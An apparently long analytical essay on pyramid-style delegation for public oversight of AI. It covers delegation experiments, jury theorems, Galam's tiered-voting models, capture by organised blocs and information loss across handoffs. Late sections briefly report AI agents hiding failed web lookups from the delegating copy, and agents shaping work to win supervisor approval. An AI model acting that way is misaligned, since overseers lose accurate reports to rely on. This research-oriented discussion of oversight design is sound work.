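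Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as the best strategy required. In groups of five, even people whose hints were at least 65% reliable gave up their vote 37% of the time. The resulting differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. To get a clearer comparison, the researchers resampled their data 100,000 times and looked only at decisions where delegation and voting by everyone gave different answers. Voting by everyone did better in about 70% of the resampled experiments for small groups and 67% for large ones.

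The second experiment was closer to real life because nobody knew exactly how reliable anyone was. Online participants, 275 of whom could delegate, watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and said which way some of the dots were drifting. The researchers labelled the top fifth of participants over the previous 40 tasks as experts. In the easier version, these experts were right 63% of the time and everyone else 58%, but participants guessed that the experts were right 71% of the time. The best fifth in a single block of 20 tasks scored about that well within the block, so participants may have expected recent top scorers to keep scoring at the same rate. Voting by everyone again did better than delegation, in 87% to 97% of the resampled experiments, depending on group size.

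A pyramid's rules prevent some of this, because every group sends exactly one delegate and nobody decides alone whether to give up a vote. The tendency to overrate experts is more worrying, because it arose even when the experts were better, and constituents who overrate their delegate will be slow to question or recall them.

### When everyone picks the same expert

Delegation can also make a group less accurate when every individual choice is sensible. Berinsky and colleagues describe a theorem by Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia in which each voter has some chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and delegates only to someone more competent. The rule for delegating is *local*, so each person's choice depends only on the people they know. No local rule can guarantee both that delegation will sometimes make the group more accurate (*positive gain*) and that it will never make a large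 group noticeably less accurate (*do no harm*), though both requirements seem modest.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people are each right 60% of the time and all know one colleague who is right 70% of the time. If the 1,000 vote independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all hand their votes to the colleague, the group is right only 70% of the time. Each person's choice was reasonable, but none of them could see that everyone else was choosing the same colleague. *Der Spiegel* reported a similar concentration of votes in Germany's Pirate Party, where a linguistics professor collected so many votes on the party's online platform that his vote "was like a decree".

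Kahng and colleagues also found that capping the number of votes one person can collect avoids this problem. The cap has to grow extremely slowly with the size of the electorate, and a central planner would have to enforce it. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Berinsky work, mentions a variant in which voters name several acceptable delegates and the planner chooses among them to spread the votes out.

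Researchers disagree about how often the problem would arise in practice. Caragiannis and Micha found cases in which local delegation does much worse than either direct voting or a dictator. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) replies that their critique has "little or no relevance" in the real world. Berinsky and colleagues model delegation as partly random but leaning towards competent people. They prove that liquid democracy then almost always reaches the right answer in large electorates, provided that delegates are clearly more competent on average than the public and that no one person's share of the votes stays large as the electorate grows.

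A pyramid avoids the worst case because every member of the top tier has one vote. But that guarantee does not cover a pyramid, because the top tier has about 100 members however large the public is, so each member's share of the votes stays at about 1%. The crowd's independent information no longer protects the decision, and the hundred judges have to be good enough to make up for the loss. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) suggests that they might be, arguing that liquid democracy could be worse at finding the truth than both direct voting and some forms of representative government.

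On questions about AI, the crowd may have little information for delegation to lose. The theorem's warning applies when most voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Landa and Pevnick doubt that this is safe to assume, because well-funded campaigners can shift opinion whether or not they are right. If each of 1,000 people were right only 45% of the time about whether an AI system was safe, a majority vote would almost always give the wrong answer, and even a mediocre expert would do better.

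### Judging work one could not do

Tiered delegation assumes people can judge others more skilled than they are. Some managers say people should delegate only what they could do themselves, even if slowly and badly. A manager who has done the job knows how long it should take and which mistakes are easy to hide, and can step in when something goes wrong. But a little knowledge may be enough, since someone moderately good at a job can often recognise someone excellent. On this view, a complete beginner can at best avoid obvious frauds.

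The usual reply to the strict view is that doing a job and judging it are different skills. Brilliant engineers and salespeople often make poor managers of their peers, and someone who cannot wire a house can still hire an inspector. The two skills differ most when results are visible, as with a meal or a song, and least when faults stay hidden, as with bad wiring that looks perfect until it catches fire. Much AI safety work is closer to the second kind, which supports the strict view.

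The strict rule is easier to satisfy in a tiered structure than it seems. Members of the lower tiers delegate the job of choosing people, which they have just done themselves. Members of tier 6 delegate the job of judging AI, which many of them could probably do roughly with enough time. The rule fails only at the last link, where the top tier judges work that no human could have produced.

Landa and Pevnick (2022) distinguish the technical expertise of a public health expert, who knows how disease spreads, from the expertise of a good legislator, who can assess what such experts say and turn it into workable policy. The legislator does no research but knows enough to question those who do, which creates a chain of accountability from voters to specialists. If the top tier has the same role, lower tiers should look for people who question experts well, and the best computer scientist in a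 group may not be the right choice. This also makes selection a little easier, because people can watch a neighbour question a speaker but not analyse a neural network.

A narrow job also requires less trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a person should let an AI system decide for them, but its mathematics would apply equally to a human delegate. To hand over *every* possible decision, a person must trust the agent totally, meaning that if they learned the agent expects a quantity to be at least some value, they would expect the same. The agent's values must also match the person's almost perfectly.

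For a limited set of decisions, the standard is much lower. In one of their examples, a person who thinks the chance of rain is 50% knows that a timid adviser will put it at 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. The person disagrees with both figures but still does better by letting the adviser decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the odds. Similarly, constituents need not agree with a judge's politics or exact estimates if the judge decides only a few kinds of question and leans the right way on them. However, they have to know which way the judge leans.

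### What record could reveal a good overseer

Landa and Pevnick argue that voters have an easier job than officials because outcomes are easier to judge than policies. For example, people can see that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it, and it is easier to know that there have been no major terrorist attacks than how to prevent them. The terrorism example is less reassuring because a year without attacks may reflect good security or good luck. AI oversight has the same problem if serious failures are rare.

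Made-up figures illustrate how severe the problem is. Suppose one in 200 of the systems a careful judge approves later causes serious harm, compared with one in 50 for a careless judge. After 50 approvals, the careful judge has a 78% chance of a clean record and the careless judge has a 36% chance, so a clean record is only about twice as likely to come from the careful judge. It would take about 200 approvals without a failure, or 20 years at ten a year, for a clean record to be 20 times as likely to come from the careful judge. If three-quarters of the failures never came to light, it would take about 800 approvals.

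Counting failures would also reward judges for rejecting too many systems. A judge who rejected everything would have a perfect record, and nobody would learn which rejected systems had been safe. Constituents would need to know how many systems a judge rejected and what the public lost as a result, but that loss is hard to estimate.

Constituents could instead look at how a judge reaches verdicts. Landa and Pevnick point out that people can agree to trust a prediction market over an astrologer without knowing which forecast will be right, because they can see why one method should work better. Constituents could similarly ask whether a judge looks for evidence against the answer they expect and says beforehand what would change their mind. People can spot these signs early and with little technical knowledge, but a persuasive candidate could learn to imitate them.

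Test cases with planted flaws are harder to fake, and scores on them would not depend on charm. Candidates could take them before selection as well as afterwards. Suppose candidates' true rates of catching planted flaws average 70%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A candidate's score on five cases would then correlate with their true rate at about 0.45, and a score on twenty cases at about 0.7, which is higher than the r = 0.5 in the table.

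Planted flaws may differ from real ones. If skill at finding planted flaws correlates at 0.5 with skill at finding real ones, scores on the twenty-case test would correlate at only about 0.35 with skill at finding real flaws. Using new cases in each tier would stop luck from carrying over between rounds, but every tier would still favour people who find the kinds of flaw that the test's designers already know about.

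## Accuracy and minority control when votes are counted in tiers

A pyramid with competent members can still reach the wrong result because of how it counts votes. Each group sends up one delegate, whether all nine members backed that person or only five, so the size of the losing side doesn't affect later counts. This matters whenever delegates stand for a side. If candidates differ mainly over how strict to be with AI developers, a vote for a person is in effect a vote on that question. Most research on such counts is mathematical and deals with choices between two options, and none of it comes from people judging AI.

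### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a crowd can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number n of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and each person is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) p<sup>j</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−j</sup>, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n,

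where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero, and the best group is a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes results of this kind as the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy.

Grofman, Owen and Feld list the assumptions that voters decide independently, are equally competent and use simple majority rule. They also assume that exactly one of two alternatives is correct, and that each is equally likely to be correct before the vote. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) adds the assumption that everyone votes, or at least that abstention is unrelated to competence.

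Questions about AI rarely meet the theorem's conditions. "Is this system safe enough?", for example, has more than two sensible answers, and most people would draw on the same few sources to answer it. But the theorem still provides a standard for measuring how tiers affect a vote.

### Why counting in tiers loses accuracy

Take nine people who are each right 60% of the time. If they all vote together, the majority is right 73.3% of the time. If they form three groups of three, each group's majority is right with probability

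0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and a majority of the three groups is right with probability

0.648³ + 3 × 0.648² × 0.352 = 0.716.

Counting the votes in tiers is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than a simple majority vote. The two methods disagree only when the nine people split five to four. Suppose five are right, but three of them are in one group and the other two are in separate groups. The correct side then wins one group and loses two. Splits like this turn a correct majority into a wrong verdict 5.4% of the time. The reverse, in which four correct voters win two groups by two to one, happens 3.6% of the time. Tiers change more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right because five correct votes are more likely than four when people are better than chance.

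When people are worse than chance, the effect reverses. If each person is right 40% of the time, the tiered vote is right 28.4% of the time and the direct vote 26.7%, though a single person would be right more often than either.

Philip Boland proved in 1989 the general result that voting in two stages is less likely to produce a correct decision than a direct vote. Georgiou (2015) explains in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* that splitting voters into teams lowers the number of votes a side needs to win, which makes a wrong decision more likely. Berg and Paroush (1998) extended the analysis to many tiers in *Collective decision making in hierarchies*. They proved that, for a fixed number of voters, each added tier lowers the chance of a correct answer, so a single direct vote is the most accurate. They suggest that an organisation may accept this loss of accuracy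 to save time and money.

Accuracy also depends on the shape of the hierarchy. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, found that accuracy is lowest when there are about as many groups as people in each group. This contradicts a conjecture, prompted by Boland's work, that many small groups always do better than a few large ones. Böttcher and Kernell proved the finding for large electorates and extended it to more tiers. For a given number of tiers, accuracy is lowest when groups are the same size at every tier, as in a regular pyramid. With 729 voters and three tiers, that means nine groups, each made up of nine smaller groups of nine people. However, Kao and Couzin found that the choice of shape matters much less than having groups at all.

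For a large public, the accuracy lost by voting in tiers depends on how close people are to guessing. Suppose 531,441 people vote in groups of nine, and six rounds reduce their votes to one verdict. If each person is right 50.1% of the time, a direct vote is right 93% of the time and the tiered vote only 71%. Kao and Couzin measure such losses by *effective group size*, the size of the direct vote that would be equally accurate. Here it is about 77,000, so using tiers reduces accuracy as much as discarding roughly 85% of the votes. But if each person is right 51% of the time, both methods are almost never wrong. Tiers therefore make little difference to a large public's accuracy unless its members are barely better than chance, as they may well be on technical questions about AI.

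### What delegates could add

Pivato accepts Berg and Paroush's theorem but replies that delegates with a free mandate do more than repeat their groups' votes. They can act on new arguments and propose options that were not on the ballot, and their groups have picked them for competence.

In the nine-person example, three delegates who judged the question for themselves and voted independently would match the direct vote of all nine if each delegate were right 66% of the time. That is only six percentage points above the average member, and a group that knows its members might be able to choose delegates who are that much better. However, the accuracy delegates need rises steeply with the size of the public, because a direct vote of a million people who are each right 60% of the time is almost never wrong. Pivato's reply is therefore strongest on questions the public knows little about.

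The consensus that Pivato expects within groups would also prevent many of the narrow splits that cause errors. But when nine people reach agreement by talking, their judgements are no longer independent, and if one confident member has persuaded the rest, the group is only as accurate as that member. Pivato concedes that agreement is less likely in higher tiers, where views differ more, and in urgent decisions.

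Despite these replies, Pivato calls the theorem a "cautionary tale". A pyramid that only counts votes, like the US Electoral College, would be a poor substitute for a direct vote.

### When grouping helps

If most people learn about an AI system from the same news story, or ask the same chatbot about it, they will tend to make the same mistake, and most added voters will repeat it. Kao and Couzin studied this problem in a model of animal groups such as fish schools and bird flocks. Each animal has a 60% chance of relying on its own observation, which is right 65% of the time. Otherwise it follows a cue that is the same for every animal and right half the time.

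In a very large group, 39% of the animals vote correctly because of their own observations (0.6 × 0.65), and 40% follow the shared cue. So 79% vote correctly when the shared cue is right, and only 39% when it is wrong. The majority therefore always sides with the shared cue and is right half the time. A small group does better because, by luck, it sometimes has too few animals following the shared cue to decide the vote.

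Kao and Couzin found that a single group in these conditions is most accurate with five members, when it is right about 62% of the time. A direct vote of 51 animals is right only about 53% of the time. Dividing the 51 into seven subgroups with one vote each raised accuracy to about 58%, because it in effect discarded votes, making the group as accurate as a direct vote of 18.4 animals.

That result offers little support for a pyramid, because the best division was very uneven, with six animals on their own and the other 45 in one subgroup. Seven groups of seven would be right only about 55% of the time, and five animals picked at random would be right more often than either arrangement.

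Grouping also helps only if the shared cue is strong enough to swing a large vote. In this example, if more than 77% of the animals relied on their own observations, a large direct vote would almost always be right and grouping would reduce accuracy. Near that threshold, a designer would need to know how much people share sources before choosing a structure. Reducing the sharing would be safer, for instance by having each group hear from a different independent tester of the AI system.

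Uneven turnout can also favour tiers. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, three people vote in each of two groups and five vote in a third. Voters in the first two groups are right 90% of the time, and those in the third are right 10% of the time. In a direct count, the six accurate voters face five inaccurate ones, and the majority is right 68% of the time. If each group instead casts one vote, decided by its own majority, the two accurate groups can outvote the third, and the result is right 95% of the time.

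The tiers correct for low turnout among the better-informed groups. If turnout is unrelated to competence, the direct vote is still better. If the better-informed groups turn out in larger numbers, counting by group discards that advantage. Nobody knows which pattern would hold in a pyramid overseeing AI, where engineers might be too busy to attend or might be the only people who do.

### The smallest bloc that can control the top

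Counting votes in tiers lowers accuracy and also lets an organised minority win. Böttcher and Kernell compare ways of dividing 81 voters. In a direct vote, a side needs 41. With three groups of 27, it needs 14 voters in each of two groups, or 28 in all. With nine groups of nine, it needs five voters in each of five groups, or 25.

The last case extends to any number of rounds. To control one delegate, a bloc needs five of the nine people who choose that delegate. To control each of those five, it needs five of the nine people below them, and so on. After k rounds, it needs 5<sup>k</sup> of the 9<sup>k</sup> voters, a share of (5/9)<sup>k</sup>. The table also shows what happens if a group requires more than a bare majority.

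| Rounds | 5 of 9 votes needed | 6 of 9 votes needed | 7 of 9 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 67% | 78% |
| 2 | 31% | 44% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| 6 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 22% |

These are the shares a bloc needs to control one person at the top. A bloc that wants a majority of the top tier can ignore the other seats, so it needs only about half that share of the public. In a pyramid of 100 million people in groups of ten, where six votes win, each of the 100 top seats requires 46,656 well-placed supporters. A bare majority of 51 seats requires about 2.4 million people, or 2.4% of the public. Pivato assumes that groups would demand two-thirds support and gets 4.1%, although the formula gives 4.4%.

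The figures are lower limits, because they assume that the bloc never wastes a vote. If the bloc did not coordinate and people joined groups of nine at random, a bloc of 3% would have a majority in about three groups in a million. It would probably have no delegates left after the second round.

In Pivato's self-chosen groups, members of an open faction mostly join each other. A bloc of 3% that fills its own groups wins each of them by nine votes to none, although five votes would be enough. If its delegates stick together in every tier above, the bloc gets about 3% of the top tier. This is fair, and much better for an honest minority than random groups would be.

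A secretive bloc could instead use the freedom to choose groups by placing five members in each group and recruiting four outsiders to fill the remaining places. Pivato would let groups meet online, so the members could live anywhere. The task also gets easier at higher tiers because the bloc has fewer people to place. In a public of 531,441, it has to place 15,625 people in the first tier, 3,125 in the second and 625 in the third.

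Pivato considers such a plot "highly implausible" because members know each other's views, and outsiders would leave a group that a cabal obviously ran. The cabal's members would soon be alone in their own groups, with only their fair share of the seats.

This is convincing for a movement with a broad political programme, but less so for a bloc that wants one narrow thing, such as lenient treatment of a particular AI company. Its members could agree with their neighbours about taxes and schools, argue sensibly in meetings and hide their aim until the vote on a delegate. Recall would not help, because the bloc would hold the majority in every group that could use it. But a plot involving thousands of people is hard to keep secret, and any defector could expose it. The bloc would also need many more members than the minimum if they were not perfectly placed among the groups.

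Assigning people to groups at random would make it nearly impossible for a bloc to choose where its members go, but it would also separate acquaintances, who can more easily recognise each other's competence. As a compromise, people could form circles of three or four friends, which would then be combined at random into groups of nine or ten. A bloc could still fill a whole circle, but it could not choose which other circles to join.

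### How a majority can lose at every tier

Random groups have another drawback, which the physicist Serge Galam has studied since the 1980s. In Galam (1999), *Application of Statistical Physics to Politics*, members of a population support either party A or party B and never change sides. They form random groups of three, each group elects a supporter of its majority party, and the delegates form new random groups. If a share p<sub>n</sub> of the people at one level support A, the expected share at the next level is

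p<sub>n+1</sub> = p<sub>n</sub>³ + 3p<sub>n</sub>²(1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

The first term covers groups with three A supporters, and the second covers groups with two. A share of exactly one half stays the same at every level. A smaller share shrinks at each level and a larger one grows, so the larger party eventually takes every seat. The outcome is democratic in the sense that the majority wins, but even a minority of 45% has almost no seats left after seven levels.

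Groups of four can tie, and organisations commonly keep things as they are when a vote is tied, or give the chair an extra vote. If B is in power and wins every tie, A needs at least three of the four votes, and the formula becomes

p<sub>n+1</sub> = p<sub>n</sub>⁴ + 4p<sub>n</sub>³(1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

Setting p<sub>n+1</sub> equal to p<sub>n</sub> gives the new threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. A challenger that starts below this threshold has a smaller share of support at each successive level. In Galam (2013), *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting*, a party with 70% support is eliminated in six levels.

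Larger groups tie less often, so the bias is weaker. It is still considerable in groups of ten, where the same formula gives a threshold of about 58%. The table shows the challengers' share of each level.

| Rounds completed | Groups of 3 | Groups of 4, ties to incumbents | Groups of 10, ties to incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 70% | 55% |
| 1 | 43% | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 57% | 39% |
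| 3 | 34% | 42% | 15% |
| 4 | 26% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| 6 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Galam (2008), *Sociophysics*, describes a simulation with 16,384 voters in groups of four, in which a small change in support reversed the result. Challengers lost the top post with 76.07% support but won it with 77.05%. With 68.62% support, they had no delegates in the two levels just below the top. A leader who consulted only those levels would have found no opposition, even though more than two-thirds of the base wanted a change.

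A small third party can benefit in a similar way. Suppose supporters of two large parties dislike each other so much that, in a group of three with one supporter of each party, both would rather accept the small party's candidate. If the large parties start with 45% each and the small one with 10%, Galam's rule gives the small party 85% of the seats after six rounds. A quiet faction friendly to AI developers could rise in this way as everyone's second choice, without any secret placement.

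### Which assumptions matter, and which rules would help

In Galam's model, voters never persuade each other, never consider a candidate's ability and always sit in random groups. Galam offers the model as a possible explanation for the sudden collapse of Eastern European communist parties, but stresses that such models show a basic trend, not an absolute truth. He gave each voter a fixed chance of supporting a party, so the number of supporters could vary, but the sharp dividing line between losing and winning does not depend on this simplification. Lanchier and Taylor (2013), in *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited*, fixed the number of supporters instead, and the transition became even sharper, especially in small populations.

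Random grouping matters much more. If every group were completely like-minded, each side would keep its share all the way up. Pivato expects groups to be like-minded except perhaps near the top, so the effect might be confined to the last few rounds. That could still reverse a result. If groups of ten were mixed only in tiers 5 and 6 of a seven-tier pyramid, and incumbents won ties, challengers with 55% support would get 39% of the top tier.

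A minority can stay in power because of the tie rule. In Galam's model, the share of support needed to win returns to 50% if each side has an even chance of winning a tie, or if groups have an odd number of voters. A pyramid cannot guarantee odd numbers, because people join, leave and miss meetings, so groups should settle ties by lot.

Recall reintroduces the same bias, because removing a delegate takes six votes in a group of ten and a tie leaves the delegate in place. A simple remedy would be to hold an election for every seat at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, with the sitting delegate competing on equal terms.

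Rules that protect against small blocs can make this entrenchment worse. Requiring seven votes out of ten would raise the smallest bloc that can capture a majority of the top tier from 2.4% to 6% of the public. But if groups also needed seven votes to replace a delegate, challengers in random groups would need about 73% support for their share to grow from one tier to the next. It therefore seems better to choose people by simple majority and guard against blocs through how groups are formed.

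None of these rules stops a minority from shrinking when groups are mixed. This could be a serious loss when judging AI, because the 30% of people most worried about a system may be right. Lanchier and Taylor analyse a *proportional rule*, in which a group adopts an opinion with a probability equal to that opinion's share of the group. They prove that an opinion's chance of winning equals its initial share of the population. Their proof concerns repeated discussions in a single population, but the same reasoning applies to tiers. If a group with three supporters of opinion A among its ten members sends up an A supporter 30% of the time, the expected share of A stays the same in every tier.

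Choosing delegates purely by lot would not select for competence. A group could instead draw lots to decide which side gets the seat, then let that side pick its most competent member. With random groups, a side with 30% support would usually win between 21 and 39 of 100 top seats. However, this rule depends on people declaring their side honestly. It also suits disagreements about values better than questions of fact, where there is no reason to reserve seats for a mistaken answer.

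Whatever rule a pyramid uses, its organisers could check the result cheaply by comparing the top tier's views with a random survey of the public on a few questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical progress. A survey of 1,000 people measures public opinion to within about three percentage points. If the gap is large, the top tier should have to explain it, and the organisers should examine how the groups in each tier split. A large gap would not prove that anything had gone wrong, because delegates who have studied a subject may have good reasons to disagree with the public.

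## What is lost when reports pass through tiers

Even if a pyramid selects delegates and counts votes well, people in each tier still have to pass information to the next. Verdicts and reasons go down from the top tier, and complaints and instructions about values go up. In the seven-tier pyramid for 100 million people, a message between the top and bottom tiers is handed off six times.

To decide whether to recall its delegate, a group needs a report to travel only one tier, because it hears from that person directly. Reports must pass through every tier when the public wants to know how the top tier is doing, or when the top tier wants to know how much risk the public will accept.

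### Three kinds of loss

Some detail disappears because people must shorten what they pass on, since members of the public would spend only three or four hours a year on the pyramid. If a judge writes a 50-page report on an AI system and each delegate halves it, the public receives less than a page after six handoffs, even though nobody has made a mistake. The missing pages may have contained a fact that would have changed a reader's mind, such as that the developer tested a medical system only on adults.

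Random errors occur when people misread a sentence or misremember a figure. They distort reports in different ways, so comparing several accounts of the same verdict can expose them.

People who want to please their listeners tend to distort reports in the same direction. Suppose the top tier puts the chance of a serious failure at 20%, and each person in the chain lowers the figure they heard by one-tenth to keep their constituents calm and face fewer questions. After six handoffs, the public hears 10.6%. Comparing accounts from ten such chains would not reveal the error, because all ten would understate the risk in the same way.

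Delegates who fear recall would tend to tell constituents what those constituents already believe, whether that is reassuring or alarming. Unlike deliberate concealment, this can happen without anyone lying.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes how the problem grows when AI agents supervise other AI agents. If an agent mainly needs approval, it checks its work against what it thinks its supervisor will approve, and the supervisor does the same with the layer above. Errors compound unnoticed because each layer has to trust what the previous one reports. Lumbroso's argument is conceptual, but it does not depend on the agents being machines.

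### A formula for cumulative loss

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) gives the standard model of such losses, which it uses to explain why firms do not grow for ever. A manager can supervise only a limited number of people, so a growing firm has to add layers. At each layer, subordinates carry out only a fraction *a* of what their superior intended. A firm with n layers has n − 1 handoffs, so only a<sup>n−1</sup> of the top manager's intentions reach the workers. If *a* is less than 1, adding another layer eventually costs more than it brings in.

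The same reasoning applies to reports. Let e be the share of a report that each handoff loses, so that 1 − e survives. The second handoff keeps the same fraction of what is left, which makes (1 − e)², and after k handoffs (1 − e)<sup>k</sup> survives. The share lost is therefore

1 − (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>.

| Lost at each handoff | 5 handoffs | 6 handoffs (once through seven tiers) | 10 handoffs | 12 handoffs (there and back) |
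|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 46.9% | 65.1% | 71.8% |

The formula also helps in choosing a group size. With groups of 32 instead of ten, four handoffs would be enough for 100 million people. With a 3% loss at each handoff, the total loss would be 11.5% instead of 16.7%. But delegates would have less time for each constituent's questions, and if rushed explanations raised the loss at each handoff above about 4.5%, the shorter chain would lose more than the longer one does at 3%.

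Williamson also pointed out that attention is limited. A top manager who is already busy can follow a new division only by accepting less detail about the old ones. Likewise, the more AI systems a pyramid oversees, the less its lower tiers will hear about each.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) points out that the model does not explain where the losses come from. Economists have since tried to derive them from incentives, for example by assuming that supervisors also shirk unless somebody supervises them, but Mookherjee judges that they have not fully succeeded. Theory therefore gives no value for e, and anyone running a pyramid would have to measure it there.

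The formula also assumes that every handoff loses the same share and that the losses are independent. But the first handoff, where a judge turns technical findings into plain language, probably loses the most. If it loses 20% and the next four lose 2% each, the total is 26%. Making those four perfect would reduce the total only to 20%, so effort is best spent on the first summary.

Losses are not independent if everyone drops the same kind of material. If technical caveats make up 3% of a report and every delegate leaves them out, the first handoff removes them all and later ones remove nothing more. Ten handoffs then lose 3% of the report, instead of the 26% expected if each independently lost 3%. But those caveats may be what readers most needed, and the formula weights all parts of a report equally.

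Errors can sometimes be repaired too. The economists Marris and Mueller argued that errors grow only in proportion to the number of layers, and that good monitoring can hold them down. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject both points. The first disagreement hardly matters in a short chain, since at 3% per handoff, the loss after five handoffs is 15% if errors grow proportionally and 14.1% if they compound. On monitoring, they correctly point out that no copy can be more faithful than its original. But a copy can be more faithful than the previous copy if the person making it notices that the percentages don't add up, or looks at the original.

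Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated how the quality of communication changes over time. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its leaders know too little even to work out what has gone wrong. A simulation is weak support for a claim about every organisation, but constituents in a pyramid could end up in the same position, because people who receive only poor reports may be unable to tell that they are poor.

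### Experiments with chains of people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this in the early twentieth century by having people pass stories, arguments and drawings along a chain. In one chain, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings and that conclusions could be reversed. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details, which suggests that asking delegates whether they reported accurately would reveal little. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a 2014 review by Roediger and colleagues, who found the same pattern in nearly every later experiment of this kind. These accounts show that retelling distorts messages but give no error rate for each link.

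In *Organizational Design and Error Propagation* (2023), Breitmoser, Xue and colleagues arranged 252 people at a Chinese university in chains of nine. The first person saw a string of 12 characters and had 20 seconds to copy it, the second copied the first person's version, and so on. Some participants could win 50 yuan (about $7) for matching the original themselves, while others could win it only if the last person in the chain matched it. Each condition produced 252 completed chains.

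People copied what they saw correctly 96% of the time when their own result counted and 94% of the time when only the last person's did. By the ninth person, 68% and 61% of the messages, respectively, still matched the original. Williamson's formula predicts 69% and 57%, so it is fairly accurate for simple copying errors. When only the last result counted, 35% of final copies were wrong purely because of earlier mistakes and only 2% purely because of the last person's own, so a careful delegate at the end of a chain offers little protection.

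In two further conditions, participants could pay 3 or 15 yuan to see the original next to the copy. They did so in only about one turn in six, but this raised accuracy at the end of the chain to between 80% and 89%. (Two tables in the 2023 draft give different figures.) About 85% of these checks were unnecessary because the copy was already right. Participants also left many wrong copies unchecked, understandably, since a wrong string of random characters looks much like a right one.

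The experiment isolated random error, because participants didn't have to summarise the message and gained nothing by changing it. Real reports have meaning, which makes some errors easier to notice but gives people more ways to misunderstand.

The kind of information people pass on probably matters too. A survey of 215 departments, based on 2,363 questionnaires, compared two ways of controlling staff. Control through measured results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while control through watching behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. A judge's score on test cases with known answers would therefore probably reach the public with less loss than a description of how carefully the judge reasoned.

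Passing on unfinished work is harder than passing on a message. In an experiment in late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before handing the notes and code to somebody who had never seen it. One programmer working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes to solve each puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

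Some participants opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it. They made more progress when the previous person had left a small task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. In the longest chain, of 41 people, one wrong line of code was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

The organisers thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for beginners, but they had not made a rigorous comparison. Experienced teams might have done better, and the organisers could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor results. They did not continue the project. The experience suggests that passing on everything can fail as badly as passing on too little. A member of tier 2, who has about 80 minutes a month, would be in much the same position as a relay player with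 a ten-page document.

### Chains of AI systems

AI systems now routinely delegate work to each other, and researchers can see exactly where information is lost. Findings from these systems involve no people, so they are useful only as an analogy for human delegation.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four language models questions such as when five books came out. Each model searched the web itself in one arrangement, and in another had to pass the searching to a second copy of itself, which returned only an answer. For facts from before their training data ended, the models were right 77% of the time on average in both arrangements. For newer facts, they were right 75% of the time when working alone and 66% when delegating.

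Information was lost on both sides of the handoff. The first copy sometimes added false details to its request, such as describing a new novel as a film. The second copy sometimes failed to open a web page and did not report it, so the first kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In one case the first copy rejected the answer it received because it "remembered" a different date. Telling the second copy to report its failures helped only a little.

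Both copies had the same ability, so a gap in competence cannot explain these errors. The delegating model did worse when it knew little about the subject, because it asked bad questions and could not judge the answers. Members of the lower tiers may have the same difficulty with AI. If so, a standard list of questions for their delegates would help.

A gap in competence can also do harm. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that strong models accepted false records much more often when a weaker model read the files for them, but not when the reader was equally strong or the files were sound. In a pyramid, the equivalent would be a top-tier judge who relies on a less able assistant to read the evidence. The judges should therefore read the most important evidence themselves.

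### Whether the failures of bureaucracies carry over

Some AI researchers hope to answer very hard questions by dividing them among a large hierarchy of reasoners, each handling a small part. The relay experiment explored an assumption behind such plans. In a related thought experiment called HCH, a person answers a question with help from simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Researchers disagree about whether such a hierarchy would fail in the ways large organisations do.

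Optimists point out that employees have different interests and cost money. Copies of one person would share the same values, and there could be as many of them as needed. They could spend more than 99% of their effort checking each other, which no company could afford. They could also pass the original question down unchanged and ask about anything ambiguous at every step.

Sceptics reply that organisations also fail when everyone means well. Even start-ups with 20 committed employees have many coordination problems. Sceptics think the main obstacle is a shortage of clean ways to divide a problem so that people can work on one part without understanding the rest. Somebody who lacks expertise also struggles to recognise it in others, and consulting more people who lack it does not help. If the person at the top does not know which questions to ask, they will not notice when the people below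 them fail to ask those questions.

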